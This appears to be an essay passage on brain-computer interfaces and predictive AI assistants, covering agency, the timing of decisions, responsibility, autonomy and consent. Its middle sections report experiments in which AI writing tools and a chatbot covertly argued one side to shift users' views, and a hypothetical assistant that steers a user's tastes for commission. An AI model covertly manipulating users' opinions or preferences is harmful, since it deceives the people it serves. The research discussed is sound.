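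The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) found 73 studies of BCIs that used surveys, interviews or similar methods. Most assessed whether the technology was usable, and there was comparatively little in-depth work on how users experience themselves. Only 11 of the 42 works on BCI ethics analysed in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) were empirical.

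### Trading control for speed

Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, told Scientific American that AI gives users an "interesting dial" between agency and speed. In the simplest form of shared control, the system mixes two commands:

movement = (1 − β) × user's command + β × machine's command

where β runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the user steers a robotic arm left towards a cup at a speed of 1, and the machine guesses that she wants the glass on the right. With β at 0.3, the arm still goes left, but at a speed of 0.4. With β at 0.7, it goes right at the same speed, against her instruction.

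When the machine predicts the user's intention correctly, the gains are large. In 2016, John Downey and colleagues reported on two people with paralysis in all four limbs (tetraplegia) who used implants to move objects with a robotic arm. Both succeeded more often and found the task easier when a vision system helped position the hand for grasping. One participant lifted one of two closely spaced objects in 92% of trials. In 2025, Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested AI "copilots" with an EEG cap. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets on a screen at 3.9 times the unassisted rate and moved blocks with a robotic arm, which the participant could not do without it.

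These comparisons are much stronger evidence of a benefit than a demonstration would be, although each involved very few people with paralysis. The tasks also suited the machine, because the user could sensibly be reaching for only a few things. The main results concern performance and do not show whether users felt that they were the ones acting.

That feeling, the sense of agency, can be measured. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment with a paralysed man whose implant controlled electrical stimulation of his forearm. When he tried to open his hand, for instance, the system sometimes closed it instead. Separately, a virtual hand on a screen showed either the movement he had attempted or its opposite. After each attempt he answered the question "Was it you who generated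 the movement?"

He consistently said yes when both the real and the virtual hand did what he had attempted, and no when both did the opposite. When only one hand matched, his answers varied, and they depended partly on the phase of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex (the point it had reached in its cycle) about a quarter of a second before the movement. Bertoni and colleagues, using EEG, found a related effect in healthy people. Two identical movements can therefore feel different because of the state of the user's brain beforehand, which a designer cannot simply set.

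According to one influential theory, the sense of agency arises when the brain compares what it expected with what happened. This fits the paralysed man's answers and the interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, whose participants tended to feel they had caused an output when it was the one they had in mind. Nancy Smith's case is harder to explain, because the notes were right but did not feel like hers. Perhaps they sounded before she had formed an expectation to compare them with.

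People can also feel in control when they are not. In 2014, Vlek and colleagues told participants that a BCI was controlling a virtual hand's gestures. The BCI did nothing, but participants still rated their control highly. If a shared-control system usually does what its users would have done, they may feel that its guesses are their own choices. Angle wonders whether users will "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place". Their sense of agency matters for their well-being, but it can't be the only test of who is acting.

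Neuralink has since gone much further in favouring speed. *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a demonstration that October with Kenneth Shock. He imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent took over the computer and opened YouTube. Shock gave one command and Grok chose the steps, whereas someone steering a cursor might need dozens of small commands for the same job and would watch each one. Shock called the agent deliberately, but the user of such an agent may not know about a particular step until after it has happened.

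### What happens in the brain before a decision

Whether an implant takes something away from its user by acting before they are aware depends on what the early brain activity it detects is. The dispute over this activity began with an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Volunteers moved a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. EEG showed a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, that began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the volunteers reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it.

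Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person does. If so, a device that acted at the start of the build-up of brain activity, about a third of a second before the person knew of the decision, would carry out a decision already made.

Some philosophers have replied that BCIs can give conscious decisions a larger role than ordinary movement does. A device that waits for its user to deliberately imagine a movement responds to that conscious effort, and her brain's earlier preparation has no effect on it. This argument works well for devices that do wait, but a decoder that learns from all the activity around the effort may start to respond to the activity that precedes it, as Nancy Smith's apparently did.

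Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different reading of the readiness potential in 2012. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. In each short interval Δt, the activity x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

where I is a weak, steady push to move at some point and k is a leak that pulls the activity back down. Researchers who look only at the moments before movements select the occasions when the activity rose all the way. Averaging those occasions produces a smooth ramp, even if no decision started it. The times when activity rose and fell again are missing from the average because nothing happened.

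On this account, a device that fires early would often act on activity that was going to fade. If we ignore the push and the leak, activity is equally likely to rise or fall at each step. Once it is halfway from its resting level to the threshold, it has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold before it returns to rest. At 90% of the way, the chance is 90%. If a device fired at the halfway point, half of the acts it produced would therefore not have happened without it, and firing earlier would increase that share. Its designers would miss this if they tested it only on recordings that ended in a movement.

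People can also change their minds shortly before they move. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had volunteers play a game against a computer that monitored their brain activity for the readiness potential. The volunteers tried to press a pedal with a foot before a red light came on, and had to stop if it did. They could usually still cancel the movement if the light appeared at least 200 milliseconds before the foot was due to move. With less warning, they could not keep the foot from starting to move.

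A device that fires 500 milliseconds before a movement would have begun therefore takes away about 300 milliseconds in which the user could have cancelled the movement. A paralysed user may have no other way to stop the act, since her own muscles are not involved. One solution is to use the early signal only for preparation. The system could load the note or plan the arm's path, but wait for later confirmation before taking any external action. It would lose some speed, but not all.

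All these timings rely on people reporting when they intended something, and such reports are less reliable than they seem. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, tested the same man who took part in the agency experiment. He thought his movements happened about half a second before they did, and that his intentions came about 70 milliseconds before that. When the researchers secretly switched off the stimulation, so that his hand did not move, he thought his intention had come about 200 milliseconds earlier still, which means that what happened after the intention affected when he thought he had formed it.

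An error of that size matters for Nancy Smith, whose device reportedly acted hundreds of milliseconds early. How early a device acts also depends on where its electrodes are. Noel and colleagues found that, on average, their participant's motor cortex became active at nearly the moment he reported intending to move, give or take about 120 milliseconds. They cite earlier recordings in which neurons further forward in the brain fired up to a second and a half before the reported intention. Devices confined to the motor cortex may therefore act only slightly early. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, told Scientific American that all the developers hope to go "further back in time in the brain".

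### The contemplation conundrum

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, plays chess on a computer by imagining the cursor moving. Suppose he considers moving a pawn to d4, pictures it, and then settles on d3. In *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, Mehta (2025) argues that if the device moved the pawn to d4, the act would be voluntary yet unintentional.

The argument uses two conditions for intentional action from the philosopher Alfred Mele. The content condition requires that the person's intention accurately represent the actual movement. The guidance condition requires that the person control how the movement unfolds. Both are needed to exclude lucky accidents. If a man means to knock over a vase, and the thought makes him so nervous that he stumbles into it, the result matches his intention, but he did not knock it over intentionally.

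In ordinary action, an intention leads directly to a movement. A BCI user has to add a step:

intention → imagined movement → effect on the screen

Mehta divides imagining into contemplation (Xα) and imagining the chosen move (Xβ). When Xβ produces an effect on the screen (Y), the user has acted intentionally. The conundrum is Xα + Y, where contemplation alone produces the effect. According to Mehta, both kinds of imagining activate overlapping brain areas, and no known marker separates them.

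A higher threshold could filter out the other moves if the chosen one were more vivid, but Mehta argues that vividness varies greatly between people and has not been shown to track commitment. People with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will, would be a useful test, since any signal that distinguished their choices could not be vividness. Training can help users produce cleaner signals, but it is long and tiring, and it requires them to discipline their private thoughts to suit the machine.

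The word "voluntary" is the weakest part of the argument. Mehta defines a voluntary act as one in which the person determines whether, when and how it happens. Arbaugh chose to think about d4, but he didn't determine whether, when or how the pawn moved. It seems more accurate to say that he voluntarily imagined a move and the device made it.

The example also makes the problem look more frequent than it probably is. Arbaugh's implant is in the motor cortex, and he has to bring a cursor to the pawn and move it. Thinking that d4 looks strong would not move the cursor unless he also imagined its path. Kunz and colleagues also found a "motor-intent" signal for speech, which suggests that attempted and imagined actions can be easier to tell apart than Mehta supposes. But that signal can't separate a chosen move from a rejected one when the user controls the device by imagination alone.

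The problem is more serious for implants in planning areas. Andersen's team recorded from a BCI user's parietal cortex during games of blackjack. Some neurons responded to the value of a card, others tracked the running total, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. A decoder there would pick up the deliberation as well as the decision. It might learn to separate them, but a designer who wanted the fastest response would have a reason not to wait for the decision.

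Mele's conditions also show how the earlier cases differ.

| Case | Does the result match the intention? | Does the user guide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbaugh imagines his chosen move and the pawn makes it | Yes | Yes, through the device |
| Arbaugh is considering d4 and the pawn goes there | No | No |
| Nancy Smith's piano plays the right note early | Yes, since she had chosen the tune | Doubtful |
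| Synchron's system replaces a slip with the right option | Yes | No |
| Bradford Smith approves a draft from Grok | Yes, if it says what he means | Partly, since he can reject it |

The piano and the automatic correction share a weakness. Each does what the user intended, which is what an accuracy test would measure, but she may have had no control over whether it acted at that moment.

### Responsibility for what the device does

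If Arbaugh's device plays the wrong chess move, he loses a pawn, but a robotic arm that moves wrongly could injure someone. Mehta builds on the work of Steinert and colleagues, who ask whether BCI users experience what happens as their own action. Mehta objects that this leaves out whether it actually is their action. The objection is fair, because the sense of agency can easily mislead. But Mehta accepts their point that every BCI action is "non-basic", meaning that the user does it by doing something else, such as imagining a movement. That alone cannot make BCI actions unintentional, because people intentionally turn on lights by pressing switches.

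Steinert and colleagues distinguish active BCIs, which respond to something the user does on purpose, from passive ones, which monitor states such as tiredness. Mehta discusses only active devices. An implant that acts before the user tries to move is nominally active, but at that moment it works more like a passive one. Giving the user a chance to stop the movement would help, though some philosophers doubt that this is enough. In their view, being able to stop a movement does not make it the user's action if she neither started nor guided it.

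In *When Thinking is Doing* (2020), Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu discuss blame using the example of Bob, whose robotic arm moves when he vividly imagines a movement. During an argument the arm punches Alex, and Bob says he never meant it to. This would be hard to believe from someone with an ordinary arm, but Bob might be telling the truth, because an angry person can picture a punch without deciding to throw one.

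Rainey and colleagues hold that responsibility depends on how much control a person had and what she could have foreseen, as well as what she intended. This limits what follows from Mehta's conclusion. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at her phone is to blame even though she did not intend to hit anyone. Bob's limited control seems to excuse him, but he knew his control was limited when he put the arm on.

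Their solution is to ask why the person was using the device. Nina needs a BCI wheelchair to live her life, while Rick rides one for fun. If both accidentally hit a bystander, Rick is more to blame because he took a foreseeable risk without needing to. Nina is blameless if the decoder malfunctioned or the chair could not stop in time, but not if she ignored the chance of hitting someone. A healthy person who bought an early-firing device to save a few seconds would be in Rick's position.

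Rainey and colleagues also see the value of a veto. A speech device could play each sentence privately to the user before saying it aloud, though this would probably make speech slower than normal conversation. For a robotic arm, they think an extra check might demand too much of a user who is already concentrating hard, and it would rule out quick movements.

People who use BCIs and people who don't may disagree about who is to blame. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, an editorial in *NanoEthics*, reports a German survey by Jennifer Schmid and colleagues that found strong support for holding users responsible for what they do through a BCI. In another study by the team, users tended to deny responsibility, at least for actions that failed or did harm.

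A device that acts early strengthens the users' case. Nina can practise steering and learn where her chair is unreliable, but she cannot train herself to decide sooner. The manufacturer usually sets how much evidence the decoder needs before it moves the chair. If the company lowered that threshold to make the chair feel more responsive, and the chair set off while she was still wondering whether to cross the road, the company should bear most of the blame.

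## Whether anticipating people's wishes changes them

An implant that fires early takes over a single movement, but an assistant that acts every day for years on its guesses about a user's wishes might also change what she wants. Whether that would make her less autonomous depends on what autonomy requires, and philosophers have given two main kinds of answer.

### Endorsing a motive and having a choice

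On the first account, a person is autonomous when she acts on motives she endorses. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and accept or try to change them. A person may need few options to be autonomous in this sense. For example, a nun under a vow of obedience can be autonomous if she stands by the vow.

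In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz held that autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances, which must include an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide little more than when to sleep and which ear to scratch. Even if the man wholeheartedly endorses the wishes he acts on, he has almost no say in how his life goes.

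An assistant can satisfy the first account and fail the second even if it guesses correctly every time. Suppose a woman moves to a new city and lets an assistant arrange her Friday dinners. It infers that she likes Italian food and books a trattoria each week. She enjoys the meals, and if a friend asked, she would say she was happy with her tastes. But she never hears about the Thai restaurant across the street, which she might like just as much.

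Missing one restaurant doesn't make her options inadequate, since Raz did not require every option to be available. It would be more serious if the same assistant also chose which job adverts, news and invitations she saw. She could lose her independence before her options became inadequate. If the company ranks restaurants by the commission they pay, each booking may match something she wants, but the company decides which of her wants to serve. A test that measured only how accurately the assistant guessed wouldn't detect this problem.

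A defender of the endorsement account can ask whether a person would still endorse her tastes if she knew how she acquired them. John Christman proposed such a test in 1991, under which a desire is autonomous only if the person would not have resisted the process that produced it. This brings the two accounts closer together. But applying the test requires knowing where a desire came from, and an assistant can make that very hard to find out.

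### A prediction that helps to make itself true

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. With an AI assistant, this can create a feedback loop. The assistant predicts a wish and acts on it, the person gets used to the result, and her behaviour fits the prediction better. The assistant learns from that behaviour and becomes more confident in the prediction.

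Say the woman, left to herself, would choose Italian food on 60% of Fridays and Thai food on the rest. The assistant always books Italian. On half of Fridays she goes along with the booking without thinking, and on the other half she chooses as she would have anyway. If t is the rate at which she would choose Italian herself, the record of her dinners shows

record = ½ + ½t

which is 80% at the start, although her tastes haven't changed at all.

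In the next case, her tastes adapt. Each month, t moves a quarter of the way towards the rate in the record. The table shows the result, and what would have happened if the assistant had mistakenly started with Thai food and always booked it.

| Time | Would choose Italian herself | Record, if it books Italian | Would choose Thai herself | Record, if it books Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
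| 3 months | 73% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 months | 82% | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| 12 months | 92% | 96% | 88% | 94% |

The assistant made the same Italian booking every week, but its accuracy against the record rose from 80% to 96%. A designer who saw that rise might conclude that the assistant was learning her preferences. The mistaken assistant would do nearly as well by the end of the year, so the final record hardly shows which guess was originally right.

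These numbers are invented, and real tastes can move the other way. Someone who has eaten pasta ten Fridays in a row may want something different. A change in taste is also not always a loss, because people acquire tastes from parents, friends and the restaurants near their office too.

The company could leave some Fridays unbooked at random and see what she chose. In the first month this would reveal the true 60%. After a year it would reveal 92%, her taste by then, but not whether the assistant had caused it. To find that out, researchers need to measure people's tastes beforehand or compare users with similar people who had no assistant.

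In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Working with the biased AI also made their own judgements more biased. This is decent evidence for one part of the feedback loop, people moving towards the AI's view, though the experiment tested judgements about faces rather than wishes.

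### Writing with suggestions that lean one way

Writing tools provide a closer test, because they complete a thought that the writer is still forming. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) was the first large experiment on how these tools affect opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. When the others paused, a GPT-3 model suggested how to continue, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for or against social media.

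People who wrote alone argued in 28% of their sentences that social media is good and in 38% that it is bad. Those who got suggestions from a model that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those who got them from a critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the effect remained, though smaller, among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

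In a later survey, 45% of those who had written with the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. In both directions, attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. However, Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before they wrote, so they could compare groups but could not measure how any individual's opinion changed.

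Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), tested whether AI writing suggestions change people's views in two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the effect.

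In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

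About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their attitudes shifted too. They had still read the suggestions, so people may already have been influenced by a suggestion when they refuse it. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who wrote with the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

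Warnings can work in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells, and some used a simulated AI that was wrong about one kind of image. In a later phase, people who had used the AI without a warning got that kind wrong 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had worked alone throughout. Someone who doubts the AI can look at the cells again, but a writer who doubts a suggestion about the death penalty can check it only against her own opinion, which the suggestion may have changed.

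Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to find out why attitudes changed. People may have adjusted their views to fit what they had written, inferred their views from it, or found the biased arguments easier to remember. The inference explanation matters most for unspoken wishes. If some people discover what they think by writing it down, a suggestion that appears mid-sentence can influence what they conclude.

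The writers' own accounts fit this. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they wrote with an opinionated AI assistant, replaying each session on screen, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. The writers tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion in front of them, rather than what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, so the AI still chose the topic.

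Nearly all of this would pass a simple endorsement test, because the writers felt in control, could delete anything and mostly agreed with what they kept. But as Bhat and colleagues point out, the writers could not choose which ideas the AI showed them. The assistant narrowed their options without making them say anything they rejected.

The experimenters biased these models deliberately, but a model can also be biased without anyone intending it. Agarwal and colleagues compared 118 people from India and the United States who did writing tasks with and without ordinary AI suggestions. The suggestions drew Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans. This resembles the earlier problem of the prior, where people with unusual wishes get what most people want, but here the users themselves moved towards the majority.

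All these effects come from short sessions, and the opinion experiments used models that are now several generations old. Newer models might be more persuasive. It is less clear whether the shifts last or build up with daily use.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested daily use directly in a field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, when people trusted the chatbot slightly more, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other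 two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the open conversation (0.36). Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. On that measure, the open conversation shifted 21% of votes and the covert argument shifted 1%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

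Part of the difference is that people rarely saw the covert message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. After five weeks, two-thirds had not encountered it, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and a list of suggested topics to the home page. They had already chosen an issue that the chatbot would have many chances to bring up. By comparison, people raised abortion in only 0.04% of conversations.

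Rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. The covert conversations also contained less about basic income, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

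The open conversation benefited from whatever makes AI persuasive when people pay attention to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, largely because it produced more information more quickly. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, found that people argue back less when they believe they are talking to an AI, which makes them easier to persuade. They apparently see no point in trying to change its mind.

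Timing probably mattered as well. People answered the survey immediately after the open conversation, while many had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among those whose chatbot had an opportunity to discuss basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, being in the covert group made a difference of 0.099 standard deviations. This comparison is only suggestive, because Velez and colleagues did not plan it in advance and people's behaviour determined who was included.

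Yet a few minutes of autocomplete moved people by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as far as the open conversation did in this experiment. The questions were different, so the match may be partly luck. The subject may also have mattered, because the writers were composing an opinion on the topic the AI was arguing about, with suggestions coming until they finished, while the chatbot's users were asking about something else. In an earlier week, the chatbot's covert argument did concern the subject of the conversation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

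This suggests that an assistant that anticipates wishes is better placed to influence users than a chatbot with a political agenda. Arranging dinner is its job, so it can raise the subject itself and make its suggestion just as the user is deciding. However, the experiment's weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of covert argument grew over time, so the steady drift in the Friday table is far from inevitable. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on shopping, leisure or friendships, where people may care less about keeping their first opinion.

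The size of a shift is also a poor measure of harm to autonomy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the conversation that moved 21% of votes could be more respectful of autonomy than the campaign that moved 1%, if what the chatbot told people was true.

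### A market for people's plans

A company that can infer what people are about to do might sell the information. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, expect a market for it, which they call an "intention economy". Social media companies sell attention, but companies in this market would trade forecasts of what people plan to do, perhaps before those people had made up their minds.

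The University of Cambridge's account of the paper lists several signs of commercial interest. In 2021, Meta released a dataset for training systems to understand human intent. In 2023, OpenAI asked for data that "expresses human intention". Apple's App Intents, from 2024, lets developers supply predictions of what a user might do so that the phone can suggest it. These are documented examples of companies trying to infer intent, which any useful assistant has to do, but none shows a company selling a forecast of someone's plans.

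Chaudhary and Penn predict such sales. In their example, an assistant linked to a bidding network notices that a user feels overworked and offers to book a film they had discussed. They call the intention economy an industry "aspiration" for now, and Penn adds that the developments behind it are not necessarily bad. An essay written in November 2023 for Imagining the Digital Future similarly predicted that assistants would whisper advice to users on behalf of sponsors.

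Part of this market already exists, however. Advertisers have bid for years to appear beside searches such as "flights to Rome", and Google lets them target people it has classed as likely to buy a certain product soon. The market would change when the company that predicts what users want also runs the assistant they trust to act on that prediction.

Such a company could profit from a forecast by predicting better or by making the prediction come true. In the Friday example, if a Thai restaurant paid for the first few bookings, a year later it would have a customer with a 94% record, and the company could truthfully report that she likes Thai food.

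Users may turn away from a company that tries this. Even the restrained chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment seemed slightly more biased to users, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they used it about as much during the study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the strong persuasion seen in experiments is happening outside them. This is somewhat reassuring, but people probably notice a political argument more easily than a restaurant left out of a list.

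### How anticipation can extend autonomy

When someone can barely type or speak, other people often guess what they mean if a machine doesn't. Suppose a woman spells with her eyes at two words a minute. A ten-word sentence takes her five minutes, and by then her family may have changed the subject or finished the sentence for her. If a system offered the right sentence after two words, and she needed 12 seconds to find and select it, she could say about 50 such sentences an hour instead of 12.

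Real predictions would sometimes be wrong, but even a much smaller gain would let her interrupt, make a joke while it was still funny, or object to a treatment before the doctor left the room. These are new options in Raz's sense. The drafts that Bradford Smith approves help him in a similar way. Treating every prediction as an intrusion would protect such people from influence by leaving them unable to take part.

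The argument also applies to people without disabilities, because delegating is itself a choice. Dworkin argued that more choice is not always better, since choosing takes time and effort and can make people answerable for things they would rather not decide. The woman in the new city may let an assistant book her dinners because she would rather spend the time writing a novel. Insisting that she compare restaurants every Friday would override her judgment about which decisions are worth making herself.

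Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, distinguishes three kinds of autonomy. Operational autonomy covers carrying out an action, strategic autonomy covers weighing circumstances and outcomes, and moral autonomy belongs only to responsible agents. On this view, people can delegate the first two to a device without threatening the third. For example, a user who wants a drink can let a robotic arm work out its path to the cup without becoming less autonomous.

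The principle works well for robotic arms but is harder to apply to an assistant, because many everyday wishes involve both strategy and values. Choosing the quickest route to a dinner is strategy, but choosing whether a user has dinner with her mother or her boss is partly a decision about what she owes each of them. An assistant that fills her calendar may make both decisions in the same way.

People's choices are influenced even without an assistant. Supermarkets put sweets beside the till, and a smoker may go to the kiosk out of habit. An assistant that anticipated the wishes a person endorses could help them resist both influences. It could also tell the woman in the new city about the Thai restaurant. The loop in the table came from designing the assistant to always book the likeliest option, which prediction does not require.

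Some philosophers doubt that people can delegate to a machine and still act intentionally. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney draw on Elizabeth Anscombe to argue that acting intentionally means knowing what one is doing, and why, without having to observe oneself. Someone who uses AI to shade part of a drawing may only be able to explain the shading by saying that the AI did it. A sailor who hauls a rope without knowing the plan can defer to the captain, who does know it, but Zhang and Varshney think that an AI has no understanding to defer to.

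This objection is too broad if it applies to all delegation. People who follow a satnav without knowing why they should turn left still drive to the coast intentionally. The woman can likewise explain the part of her dinner that she chose. She asked for somewhere close that she would enjoy, because she wanted to get home and write. The objection is stronger when she asked for nothing. If the assistant infers that she is lonely and invites a colleague to join her, she has no reason of her own to give when the colleague asks why she invited him.

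The argument from delegation also weakens with time. She chose to delegate when she still had the tastes she brought to the city. If those tastes have since shifted towards what the assistant books, the assistant has partly produced her continued satisfaction, which is then weaker evidence that she would choose to delegate again. The natural remedy is to let her see what the assistant has left out and make it easy for her to take decisions back.

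The people with the most to gain from an assistant also find it hardest to take decisions back. The woman who spells with her eyes would need another five minutes to rewrite one slanted sentence. Even people who can edit easily may stop checking. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed came to trust the assistant and began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. None of the co-writing experiments described here focused on people for whom rejecting a suggestion is slow and tiring, so the effect on them could be considerably larger.

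Mor Naaman, who worked on several of the co-writing studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. Someone who spells with her eyes can't write a first draft every time, but she could spell one word, such as "against", before the system showed her any sentences. That would take about 30 seconds and give her something of her own to compare the sentences with.

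## Whether an unspoken wish can count as consent

An assistant that never altered its user's tastes could still act without her permission. Suppose a woman at a party finishes a glass of wine and wants another. A friend notices that she does, but she hasn't allowed him to order it on her tab. She may still be deciding whether to drive home, or she may want to be asked first.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses two imaginary devices to distinguish desiring something from authorising it. One reliably tells other people what a person desires, such as a nap, a pizza or a kiss. Even if it never failed, they would have to wait for her to authorise the thing, because she might decide not to. The other device lights up only when she waives her claim against their doing something, such as taking her car. Renzo sees no reason for someone who sees the light to wait for her to speak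 before taking the car. Other philosophers disagree because they have a different view of what consent is.

### Consent as a state of mind

On the mental-state view, consent is an attitude, which Alexander (2014) identifies in *The Ontology of Consent* as the state of waiving one's moral or legal objection to an act. Words and gestures are evidence of consent but not part of it, though they affect how much blame someone deserves for acting with or without them. On this view, an AI that could perfectly detect whether a person had waived their objection would detect consent itself, but perfectly detecting the person's desires would not be enough.

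People who hold that consent is a mental attitude disagree about which attitude it is. Renzo lists intending that the act happen and acquiescing in it as alternatives to waiving a claim. An engineer would have to choose between them before building a system to detect consent. The decoders in the experiments described earlier were trained on words and movements, not on any of these attitudes.

The best argument for the view is that it gives people the most control over what others may do to them. If consent had to reach the other person, an owner who emailed a friend permission to borrow her car would fail to give it when a spam filter caught the email, even though she had done all she could. Renzo also imagines a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent can't contact him but decides to let him have the money so that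 he won't be a thief. Renzo thinks the son then takes it with consent, though he has still been disrespectful.

Dougherty (2018), in *On Wrongs and Crimes*, replies by distinguishing two kinds of control over consent. Positive autonomy is the ability to make sure one consents when one means to, and negative autonomy is the ability to make sure one doesn't consent when one doesn't mean to. Dougherty concedes that requiring a message to arrive reduces positive autonomy, but suspects this rarely matters, since people can usually get a message through with a little effort. Negative autonomy matters more when a machine is reading the signals, because most adults have decades of practice at not saying yes but very little at keeping a passing willingness out of their heads.

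Alexander also compares consent to abandoning property. In his example, Jane leaves her unreliable lawn mower in the driveway, intending never to claim it again. If Jim takes it, he isn't a thief, even if he believes it is still hers. Dougherty (2019) answers in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* with the case of Harriet, who leaves a scarf at Ian's party. She privately decides that it isn't worth collecting, then changes her mind and asks for it back. The scarf still seems to be hers, so she can't have given it up by her private decision.

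The scarf example is a better reply about abandonment than about consent, because abandonment is final, whereas someone who lets Ian wear her scarf can withdraw permission later under either theory. But the example shows the value of a period when a decision affects no one else. A device that acted on a private decision within a tenth of a second would remove that period, and if it had sent a payment, it would be too late to withdraw permission.

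### Consent as something a person does

Dougherty holds that valid consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high, this behaviour must be communication. On this view, even a perfectly accurate reading of someone's mind is not enough for consent.

*Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) sets out the main argument, which compares consent with promising. Paula agrees that Tim may use her car while she is away, and Tim agrees to water her plants. It would be odd if Paula could consent silently while Tim had to speak to make his promise. A promise creates a duty and consent removes one, but both are useful mainly because each person knows what has changed and knows that the other knows it. Without that common knowledge, Tim can't plan a trip around the car, and Paula can't expect him to treat it as borrowed.

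In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) accept this account of promises but deny that it applies to consent. Renzo thinks the comparison assumes what it is supposed to prove. Many people believe that a promise binds only if the other person accepts it, which would explain why promises need communication without implying that consent does too. Renzo adds that siblings or partners sometimes know each other well enough to have common knowledge of a permission before anyone mentions it.

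I find neither side's argument decisive, one might say, but the practical gap is smaller than it looks.

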